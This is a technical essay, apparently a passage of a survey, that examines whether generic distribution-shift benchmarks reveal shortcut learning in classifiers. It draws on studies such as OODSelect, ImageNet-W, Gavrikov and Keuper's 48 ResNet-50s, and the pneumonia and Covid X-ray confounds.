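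The most striking result comes from models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an X-ray shows any abnormality. The OOD test used 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 on the full OOD test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays (77%).

The table gives the largest falling subset for each dataset. Terra Incognita is the wildlife collection by Beery and her co-authors, and the PACS test consists of sketches. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models have less influence on it. The numbers come from the detailed results of Salaudeen and colleagues. For the 55,000 X-rays, those results give −0.46, but their plot shows −0.60.

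| OOD test | Examples | Correlation on all | Size of subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
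| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions. That is true for the X-rays and most of the other datasets. But for Camelyon17's hospital 5 and for PACS, the rank correlation on the subset is positive, so a few extreme models may be responsible for the negative ordinary correlation. The ordinary correlation for PACS is also weak evidence, since its standard error is 0.17.

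The strong correlations on Camelyon17 don't necessarily contradict the scattered results that opened this section, because the hospitals and models differ. The patch counts show that neither hospital is the one in the official WILDS test. A set of models that includes some very weak ones can also produce a high correlation even if the good ones are scattered. On hospital 5, the rank correlation across all patches is only 0.48.

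### What the controls rule out

A search through thousands of examples might find a negative correlation by chance, and several controls address this. On random subsets of 55,000 X-rays, the correlation was 0.84, so a smaller sample alone does not reverse the trend. The negative correlations also held for models that were not used in the search. When the search and the final measurement used different model families, the X-ray correlation changed in strength but stayed negative. Subsets of different sizes, selected separately, overlapped more than arbitrary selections would.

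The examples OODSelect chooses are also not just the ones that look least like the training data. When Salaudeen and colleagues instead selected the OOD pictures farthest from the ID ones, as measured by CLIP, the correlations were often positive. For the ten PACS sketches chosen this way, the correlation was 0.52, compared with −0.48 for the ten that OODSelect chose.

Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for the break in the trend. Salaudeen and colleagues report a near-zero correlation on the examples that most models got wrong. They conclude that their method does not confuse spurious correlations with general difficulty, such as wrong labels spread evenly through the data. But their detailed results include correlations of −0.44 on the 7,500 hardest X-rays and −0.51 on the 500 hardest patches from hospital 5.

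Wrong labels could produce such a trend without any shortcut. On a mislabelled X-ray, a weak model may match the wrong label by luck, while a strong model gives the correct answer and is marked wrong. This could explain part of the decline on a subset, but probably not the whole negative trend.

A subset could also show a falling trend because it contains mostly one class. A poor model that nearly always answers "abnormal" gets almost every abnormal X-ray right, and a better model will miss some of them. The simplest version of that explanation doesn't hold here, because X-rays without any abnormality made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full test.

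### Whether a falling subset shows a shortcut

Salaudeen and colleagues interpret the subsets as failures due to spurious correlations. But they chose the examples using the models' own answers, much as Miller and colleagues broke a linear trend by choosing a shift against a particular classifier. A small example shows the effect this can have. Three models take an OOD test of 12 pictures, and the table gives the number each gets right.

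| ID accuracy | 5 pictures that favour better models | 3 pictures that favour weaker models | 4 easy pictures | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 90% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Across all 12 pictures, OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy. It falls on the three pictures that favour weaker models, and it still falls if we add the four easy pictures, which every model gets right. This subset has seven pictures, but better models do worse on only three of them. The subset of 55,000 X-rays may likewise include many that all the models get right, so its size does not show how many patients better models serve worse.

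A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. It can be close to −1 even if the best model scores only half a point lower than the worst.

A more serious problem is that such subsets can exist even without a distribution shift. In the two-feature example with r = 1, the training and test data have the same distribution, and the equal-weight classifier is more accurate than the core-only one (92.1% against 84.1%). But on the 84.1% of examples in which c points to the correct label, the core-only classifier is always right, while the equal-weight classifier is right only 96.8% of the time because s sometimes outweighs c.

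The classifier with higher ID accuracy therefore does worse on more than four fifths of the data, even though using s is the right policy. Likewise, in any set of classifiers whose weights on s lie between 0 and 1, ID accuracy rises and accuracy on this subset falls as the weight grows. Testing held-out classifiers from the same set would not reveal the problem, because they would show the same pattern. A useful further control would be to run OODSelect on ordinary ID test data and compare the sizes of the subsets where accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises. If the subset from the new X-rays were much larger, the change of hospital would be a more convincing explanation.

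In the OODSelect preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "is often" an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. In the published abstract they write, slightly more cautiously, that it "can be" one. The evidence supports the weaker statement well. A strong overall correlation does not show that better models do better on every large group of examples.

There is less evidence about causes. For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues compared patient and diagnosis records between the subset and the full test set. One category of pleural disease (disease of the lining around the lungs) appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set. Sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly, though with tens of thousands of X-rays, even a small difference can be statistically significant. These differences help describe the patients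 in the subset, but they do not identify what the models use.

Most of the other datasets have no such records. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones include centered bobcats in daylight, so daylight is a plausible candidate for the shortcut. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked language and vision-language models to describe how selected pictures differed from ID ones. For the PACS sketches, the suggestions included "extreme weather conditions", which simple drawings are unlikely to show. Salaudeen and colleagues call the results inconsistent and note that people may be unable to see some cues or put them into words.

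Vision-language models also classified the images, without fine-tuning on the ID data. Those that did better on the ID data also did better on the selected subsets, with correlations ranging from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both sets may be unfamiliar to such a model, or both may have been in its training data.

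If wrong labels caused the falling trend, better vision-language models should also score lower on the subset, at least where they can do the task. Their correlations are positive, which suggests that the trend depends on what the other models learned from the ID data. Those models may have learned a shortcut, but they may also have learned a feature that was helpful on the whole, as in the two-feature example above.

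Salaudeen and colleagues argue that some harmful correlations, such as the one between occupation and gender, are common in the real world. A benchmark that draws widely on real data will contain the same correlation in training and in testing. Models that rely on it will then appear to do well OOD, while people who do not fit the pattern get worse results. This argument answers the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it still holds across the new data as a whole. On that view, a model should use the correlation if doing so raises average accuracy, even if it causes errors on some examples, because every imperfect cue does, including legitimate ones.

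Both positions are reasonable, and which matters more depends on where a developer plans to use the model. Suppose a cue raises accuracy by 2 points for 90% of patients and lowers it by 15 points for the other 10%. The average gain is 0.3 points, so a model that uses the cue scores higher on the benchmark. At a clinic where half the patients belong to the second group, using the cue would lower average accuracy by 6.5 points.

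## Controlled comparisons: equal accuracy, different cues

Researchers can also run a generic benchmark on two models with equal ID accuracy but different reliance on some cue, and see whether the scores differ, instead of searching the benchmark for revealing subsets. Few experiments do all of this. Some hold ID accuracy fixed without measuring cue reliance, and others measure cue reliance while ID accuracy varies.

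### Retraining with new random seeds

A random seed determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training pictures. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on Google's collection of 300 million images. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce models with equal ID accuracy that behave differently on other data.

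The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The four corruptions come from ImageNet-C at the highest severity.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
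| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50s' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. It varied only about twice as much on ObjectNet, and that variation could be due to chance. If two runs are equally good overall but one is right and the other wrong on a share d of n pictures, chance alone gives a standard deviation between runs of about √(d/2n). ObjectNet has about 18,000 photographs in classes that match ImageNet. At an accuracy of 25.9%, d can be at most 38%, so chance could produce a spread of up to 0.33 points, more than the observed 0.2 points. For the 50,000 pixelated pictures, the limit is 0.18 points, so the spread of 2.4 points reflects real differences between the models.

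An average over corruptions could hide such differences. Suppose the runs' accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures of every severity and were identical on the other 14 corruptions. Their average ImageNet-C accuracies would then have a standard deviation of only 0.16 points.

Models with similar accuracy can also label the same images differently. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to about half of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with a quarter of the ImageNet pictures in the same classes. Many of the ObjectNet disagreements are between two wrong labels, since each run is wrong about three quarters of the time, but the runs still behave less alike than their accuracies suggest.

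*On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), a later study of repeated training, separated real differences between runs from chance. The real differences had a standard deviation of only 0.034 points on ImageNet's own distribution, but some runs differed significantly on shifted data. Across five test sets, runs' scores were correlated for four of the ten possible pairs: ImageNet with ImageNet-R, ImageNet with ImageNet-Sketch (a set of hand-drawn sketches), ImageNet-R with ImageNet-Sketch, and ObjectNet with ImageNetV2. Scores on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R were not significantly correlated, so a developer who picked the best run on one could not count on it being better on the other. Some correlations may have been missed, however, because small real differences are hard to detect.

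These experiments show that models with similar ImageNet accuracy can perform differently on some shifted tests. They don't show that the models use different cues, because nobody measured the cues. One model may handle pixelation better because of how it processes coarse blocks, even if it uses the same shortcuts as the others. D'Amour and colleagues did measure a cue in language models. They found that versions of BERT with nearly equal accuracy differed in how much they relied on gender, but detecting this required a test designed around gender.

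### Forty-eight versions of one network

*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) measured cues directly. It compared 48 ResNet-50s that earlier researchers had trained in different ways, using only ImageNet images. All were tested with the same software, but their ID accuracy varied from 54.5% to 80.3%.

They measured three kinds of bias:

- **Shape bias** is measured on pictures like the cat with elephant skin. It is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either shape or texture. People average 0.96, while the standard ResNet-50 scores 0.21.
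- **Frequency bias** compares accuracy on filtered pictures with accuracy on the originals. One version keeps only coarse detail (low frequencies), and the other keeps only fine detail (high frequencies).
- **The critical band** is the range of detail sizes at which added noise disrupts recognition. People have a narrower band than most models.

No single bias explained performance across all the benchmarks. Shape bias had a strong negative correlation with ID accuracy. Among models without adversarial training, it was moderately correlated with accuracy on renditions, sketches and artistically repainted pictures, but not with the other groups of tests. A preference for coarse detail was correlated with resistance to adversarial attacks but, across all 48 models, with little else. Sensitivity to fine detail was correlated with better scores on everything except those attacks, although the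 gains levelled off or reversed after a point. A narrower critical band was correlated with better ID accuracy and better scores on the robustness tests, which include ImageNet-C, but with worse resistance to attacks.

Because ID accuracy varied so much, these correlations don't directly show whether scores change when only the cues differ. But Gavrikov and Keuper published results for every model, so it is possible to compare models with nearly equal ImageNet accuracy. The table shows three such pairs, chosen to illustrate different outcomes. All figures except shape bias are accuracies in percent.

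| Training method | ImageNet | Shape bias | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8 | 0.21 | 40.9 | 35.8 | 23.5 |
| Heavily distorted pictures (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 75.8 | 0.52 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 32.6 |
| Self-supervised pretraining (DINO) | 75.3 | 0.18 | 39.6 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Augmentation that favours texture | 75.3 | 0.20 | 41.8 | 36.8 | 24.3 |
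| Simulated lens faults | 74.2 | 0.24 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 24.7 |
| Mild adversarial training | 74.1 | 0.34 | 42.0 | 38.2 | 25.3 |

In the first pair, the model that relies more on shape scores far higher on all three benchmarks. In the second, the models have almost the same shape bias, but their ImageNet-R scores differ by more than six points. In the third, shape bias differs by 0.10, but scores differ by less than one point on every benchmark. The gap between two models' scores is therefore a poor guide to how much they differ in their use of shape.

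The relation is stronger across a larger group of 23 models with ImageNet accuracies between 74.5% and 77.6%. In this group, shape bias has a rank correlation of 0.81 with ImageNet-R and 0.78 with ImageNet-C. So generic scores in this collection vary with shape bias even when in-distribution accuracy hardly changes.

But part of this relation probably comes from the training methods. Training on distorted pictures raises shape bias, and it also directly prepares a model for the distortions in ImageNet-C. Gavrikov and Keuper cite earlier work in which an augmentation method raised shape bias without improving robustness to corruption. Researchers also already suspected that models relied on texture. A developer who had never heard of texture bias could tell from these scores that some models handle drawings and corruptions better, but not why.

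### A shortcut that survives blur and noise

Gavrikov and Keuper also worried that the benefit of fine detail might come from shortcuts in the datasets. They thought this somewhat unlikely, because the benefit appeared on such different benchmarks. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) examined this kind of shortcut directly and found that using it raises scores on some benchmarks.

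Any picture can be split into wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. A *frequency shortcut* is a small set of these patterns that is enough for a model to recognise a class. Many of these shortcuts correspond to simple textures, and people may not notice them when looking at the images.

Wang and colleagues searched for such sets in six stages. At each stage they sampled many combinations containing 60% of the remaining frequency patches, filtered the training pictures to keep only those patches, and checked which combinations let the model classify the pictures best. The best combinations went on to the next stage, where the patches were smaller. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remained. If the model still recognised a class well from those alone, they counted the class as having a shortcut. For pictures of window screens,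 a ResNet-18 was right 66% of the time on the originals and 94% on the filtered versions, so the other frequencies made it less accurate.

Models generally did better on classes with shortcuts than on the others in ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. In ImageNet-R they did worse on the classes with shortcuts, and in ImageNet-Sketch the two groups were close. The results differ because the noise and blur in ImageNet-C leave much of the texture in place, while the cartoons and embroidery in ImageNet-R replace it.

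A ResNet-50 and CCT, a compact transformer, had nearly the same ID accuracy on ImageNet (80.1% and 80.6%). CCT had the most classes with frequency shortcuts of the four models tested, but it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, against 48.9% for the ResNet-50. Judged by that count of classes, a developer who took a high ImageNet-C score as a sign of fewer shortcuts would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

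This comparison is limited because the architectures differ and CCT also made good use of other information in the pictures. Classes with a shortcut may simply be easier to recognise, which would raise their scores on ImageNet-C too. A pattern that is sufficient for recognition also may not be the one the model relies on when it has the whole picture. Still, the reversal on ImageNet-R is hard to explain by easier classes alone, and shows why a tester would want benchmarks that change different things.

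### Traces of cameras and compression

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras, resizing and JPEG compression leave in the pixels. Unlike texture, these traces are normally invisible to people, but they can correlate with what a picture shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football pictures tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

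To test whether such traces affect recognition, Stojnić and colleagues labelled each test picture by comparing the network's features for it with those for stored examples. In one condition, the examples of the correct class had the same compression settings as the test picture and all other examples had different ones. In the other, they reversed this. A model unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy measures how much compression affects its recognition.

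They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with extra changes to the training pictures, namely altered colours, conversion to grey and blur. The distraction from compression fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points, from resizing from 4.2 to 1.8, and from the type of camera from 3.5 to 1.6. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, using the same comparison with stored examples, fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.3%. Accuracy on the shifted benchmarks rose:

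| Benchmark | Standard training | With extra changes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 44.2 | 45.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 34.5 | 37.7 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 26.4 | 30.0 | 3.6 |

The gains can't be due to higher ID accuracy. Weaker reliance on camera traces, an invisible cue, could explain the higher generic scores, but so could other effects of the extra image changes. Grey pictures and altered colours make a network rely less on colour, which should help with sketches whether or not the network also relies less on camera traces. Blur is also one of the corruptions that ImageNet-C tests.

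A second method gives more specific evidence. Stojnić and colleagues left several pretrained networks unchanged and added one layer after each, trained to remove information about JPEG compression from the features. The layer also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, though it was trained only on compression. Scores on the three benchmarks often rose, especially for the networks that had been most sensitive to the traces, but sometimes fell for some less sensitive networks, such as DINOv2. This pattern is consistent with the traces being part of the problem, because a general improvement to the features would be less likely to help the most sensitive networks most.

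These scores seem very unlikely to have revealed the cue to someone who did not know about it. Before the change, the developer would have had a ResNet-50 with 44.2% on ImageNet-C, which is unremarkable, since the 48 models in Gavrikov and Keuper ranged from 29% to 60% on a slightly extended version. The researchers could see the improvement only because they had a second model to compare, and they had that model because they already suspected the traces.

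Even with both models, a developer would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion, because the largest gains were on sketches and renditions, where texture and colour are the obvious explanations. The gain on ImageNet-C, which does include JPEG compression, was the smallest and might be hard to distinguish from variation between random seeds. Benchmark scores improved alongside weaker reliance on camera traces, but nothing in the scores indicated that cameras were involved.

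### Classifiers that model the whole input

Changing what a model learns to predict can also reduce its reliance on shortcuts. Most classifiers learn the probability of each label given the input, and can stop improving once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers on most training examples. A *generative classifier* instead learns p(x|y), how likely an input x is given each label y. It then picks the label with the largest p(x|y)p(y), where p(y) is how common the label is. Because it has to model the whole input, it cannot learn only the shortcut.

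*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* compares standard and generative classifiers without using knowledge of the shift to train or select models. The table gives their accuracies in percent, and the shifted score is accuracy on the worst group. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict whether the person is blond. The data includes very few blond men, so a classifier can easily use gender as a shortcut.

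| Benchmark | Standard, ID | Generative, ID | Standard, shifted | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| FMoW | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| CelebA | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The shifted scores all rose, but on Waterbirds and FMoW the ID scores rose too, and the generative classifiers stayed on the same line as the standard ones. Even the 47-point gain on Waterbirds would therefore not count as effective robustness. The generative classifiers were clearly above the line only on CelebA and CivilComments. They may also have been above it on Camelyon17, but the results there were noisy.

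CelebA and CivilComments score models on groups that someone chose because they suspected a particular cue. FMoW comes closest to testing for an unanticipated cue, but the improvement there could come from better satellite-image recognition in general. The results are therefore good evidence that avoiding shortcuts can raise scores on shift benchmarks, but weaker evidence that a generic benchmark would identify the models that avoid them.

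The CivilComments result may also have a simpler explanation. Of two language models with the same architecture and size, the standard one scored 35.7% on the worst group and 91.4% on the ID test, while the generative one scored 61.4% and 79.8%. Toxic comments are a minority in this dataset, and a typical difficult group consists of toxic comments that mention Black people. A model that called more comments toxic would gain accuracy on that group and lose it overall, even if it used the same cues.

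The paper's artificial example comes closer to a controlled comparison. The data have one reliable core feature, one spurious feature that matches the label 90% of the time, and more than a thousand pure noise features. A standard linear classifier and a generative one reached about the same ID accuracy. The generative classifier gave the spurious feature almost no weight and did equally well whether or not that feature matched the label, while the standard one did much worse when the feature didn't match. The test separates the two classifiers because the researchers knew which feature to reverse. When they made the core feature four times as noisy, the generative classifier became worse on both tests, so its advantage depends on the data.

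### Planting a cue

The most direct test would be to plant a cue in the training data, confirm that a model has learned it, and have people who don't know the cue test the model with a generic suite. A brief literature search found no experiment that ran a standard generic suite on models trained with a planted cue.

Researchers plant cues fairly often, but they usually measure reliance with test images made for that cue. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) used chest X-rays with added symbols. The symbols matched the diagnosis in 81% of the training images, contradicted it in 9% and were absent from the rest. One test set had symbols on the X-rays of patients with the corresponding condition, and another had them on the X-rays of patients without it. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*,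 planted shortcuts in four datasets of small images and tested models with and without them. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a coloured patch to images of dogs and tested its effect on patched images. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) instead examines how reliable a cue is early in training, and links lower early reliability to weaker reliance later.

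Stojnić and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment. They randomly assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and recompressed a chosen share of its training pictures with that setting. The other pictures received random settings. ResNet-50s depended more on compression when this share was larger. On the original ImageNet test, where the planted correlation was absent, strong correlations in training lowered accuracy, but weak ones caused no noticeable drop. This agrees with the two-feature example, in which relying lightly on a cue lowers accuracy only slightly when the cue merely stops being informative. Stojnić and colleagues report no ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch scores for these models.

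Running those benchmarks would be an easy next step, but the results could be misleading. No existing test set contains the planted watermark, so even an ordinary test would expose strong reliance on it. The cues behind real shortcuts often appear in new data too. To imitate that, experimenters would also have to plant the cue in the benchmark's source pictures, for example by stamping the watermark on ImageNet's test pictures before blurring them. If the watermark remained detectable after blurring, the model that relied on it might get the better score.

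The experiment would also need many training runs. If runs varied as much as the ResNet-50s did on pixelated images, experimenters would need about 90 models with the cue and 90 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference on those images.

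## Case histories: how unanticipated shortcuts were found

Unlike studies of planted shortcuts, papers that report unplanted ones often describe what first made the researchers suspicious, how they identified the cue, and whether a test on changed data had already shown a problem.

### A watermark on pictures of cartons

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov et al., 2023) reports that many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" (cardboard box) class have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a model's answer, showed that a ResNet-50 relied on this watermark to recognise cartons.

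None of the carton pictures in ImageNet's validation set, the usual ID test, has the watermark. The ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all validation pictures. In hindsight this was a weak warning, because a class can score low for many reasons, such as its resemblance to another class, and each class has only 50 validation pictures. When Li and colleagues added a watermark to the carton pictures, accuracy on them rose by 40 points. That raises average accuracy across all thousand classes by only 0.04 points, so the average could not have revealed the problem.

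Li and colleagues measured how much models depend on the cue by putting a transparent watermark on every validation picture, creating a test set they named ImageNet-W. The ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average fall across models was 10.7 points. The watermark's wording didn't have to match the training pictures to lower accuracy, so models seem to respond more to its presence than to its content.

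Some of this fall comes from the watermark covering part of the object, not from the carton shortcut. One CLIP model lost 4.4 points on ImageNet-W, although the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 0.01 points. The gain on carton pictures is a cleaner measure of the shortcut, since covering a box with writing would normally make it harder to recognise. Even the CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points on these pictures. Li and colleagues note that carton pictures in LAION, which some of these models were trained on, also have watermarks.

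### Whether ImageNet-R tracked the watermark

Li and colleagues also measured each model's ImageNet-R gap, which is its accuracy on ordinary pictures of the 200 ImageNet-R classes minus its accuracy on the renditions. Across 16 networks of various designs, this gap has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the gain on cartons and 0.57 with the fall on ImageNet-W. Models that handle renditions well therefore tend to depend less on the watermark, perhaps because larger models with more training data do better on both.

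The correlation is a poor guide to individual models. Two large transformers lost almost the same amount on ImageNet-W (4.4 and 4.5 points), but their ImageNet-R gaps were 36.5 and 6.3 points. Two versions of another transformer had similar ImageNet-R gaps (10.2 and 12.3 points), but one gained 6 points on cartons and the other 20.

The repair experiments are more informative because they start from the same network. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, with different changes to the training images. The figures are in percent for ImageNet and in percentage points elsewhere.

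| Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Fall on ImageNet-W | Gain on cartons | ImageNet-R gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.4 | 25.4 | 30 | 56.2 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3 | 5.8 | 14 | 56.2 |
| Repainted textures | 75.9 | 25.9 | 36 | 53.2 |
| New backgrounds | 76.0 | 25.0 | 36 | 54.5 |

Adding random watermarks removed more than three quarters of the accuracy drop on ImageNet-W, but the gap on ImageNet-R, the generic benchmark, stayed at 56.22 points, and ID accuracy hardly changed. This is close to the controlled comparison that the previous section looked for, with a cue that arose naturally. The ImageNet-R gap probably did not change because cartoons and sculptures rarely carry a carton factory's watermark, so relying on it does not hurt a model's performance there.

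A developer who used ImageNet-R to choose among these repairs would have picked the repainted textures. That version gained slightly more from the watermark than the original did, although the difference was three carton pictures and could be chance.

One shortcut can also hide another. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues pasted cars onto urban or rural backgrounds beside an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures. A ResNet-50 had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, but it lost 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, 11.2 when only the object was, and 69.2 when both were. A benchmark that changes only one cue could therefore greatly understate the problem.

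### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

In medicine, testing on outside data gave a clearer warning. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

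After comparing the sites, Zech and colleagues tested whether a network could recognise the hospital, and it did so for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The hospital is a powerful shortcut for predicting pneumonia because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

Heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. But removing the token would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided each NIH X-ray into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

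They then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Each of the five training sets had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
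| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The two columns rank the networks in opposite orders, as in accuracy on the inverse line. The Indiana figures are uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, so the order of neighbouring rows could be due to chance, but the gap between the columns clearly widens. In effect, Zech and colleagues controlled how useful the cue was in training, and testing on data from a single outside hospital revealed which networks relied on it.

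The outside score alone would have been misleading, however. Of the three networks trained on the natural data, the one trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana, at 0.815, against 0.756 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.725 for NIH alone. A buyer comparing those scores would have chosen the network whose training most rewarded using hospital identity. That may have been the right choice, since it was also trained on more patients, but its drop from 0.931 at the training hospitals to 0.815 in Indiana was the sign of a problem.

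The original data also contained a sign of the problem. The combined network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients and 0.733 on NIH's, about the same as the networks trained on each hospital alone. It scored much higher only when the test mixed the two groups. Scoring each hospital separately would have shown this without any data from Indiana, but someone would have had to think of the hospital as a possible cue.

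The researchers found a related cue only when they looked through the images. A network could always tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network trained to detect pneumonia could have used the scanner as a shortcut even within a single hospital.

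### Covid radiographs and confounds that travel

During the Covid pandemic, many groups reported that networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, were suspicious because of how researchers had assembled the data. The positive X-rays often came from one collection and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections matched the diagnosis perfectly.

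DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks in the same way. The Covid-positive X-rays came from figures in scientific articles and other online sources, and the negative ones came from NIH. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler networks did no better. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid, so differing definitions of "positive" were not the main cause.

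The researchers set out to pinpoint the shortcuts only after that, according to *Physics World*'s *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. A second type of network, trained to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of disease, but often changed the markers too.

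DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the finding by editing X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the markers between a Covid-positive and a Covid-negative X-ray. The model's predicted log odds of Covid for the negative one rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

The test on Spanish data gave a warning but could not expose every shortcut. The patient's position in the image differed between positive and negative X-rays in both datasets. Networks could also learn to recognise a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, and could still recognise them at new hospitals. If men made up more of the positive cases everywhere, a network that relied on sex would still benefit from this shortcut on outside data.

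DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of Covid. This is plausible, but it assumes that shortcuts account for the entire lost half and for some of what remained, and their experiments do not establish how much of the remainder came from shortcuts. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that a good score on outside data does not rule out shortcuts.

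A network trained on the Spanish data also did badly on the other dataset, even though its positive and negative X-rays came from the same region. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* later tested several collections with classifiers built to detect particular shortcuts. The classifiers found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated, including BIMCV, the source of the Spanish positives. Passing tests for these two cues is weak evidence that a collection has no other shortcuts, especially once researchers combine it with negatives from elsewhere.

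### Searching inside the network

Some researchers have looked for shortcuts without waiting for a drop in accuracy. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all of ImageNet's classes by splitting up the score that a ResNet-50 gives to each class. They took the features in the network's second-to-last layer, weighted them by their importance to the class, and found the main directions in which the class's training pictures differed. The score for class k on a picture x then becomes a sum of contributions:

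score of class k = α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … + a constant

Each α tends to respond to a particular subgroup of the training pictures. For "hummingbird", one responded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of the pictures. For each contribution, Neuhaus and colleagues generated an artificial picture that made it large. They then kept the ten contributions per class whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class. A person compared these pictures with real training pictures and marked the ones that showed something other than the class, which took about 13 hours for all thousand classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

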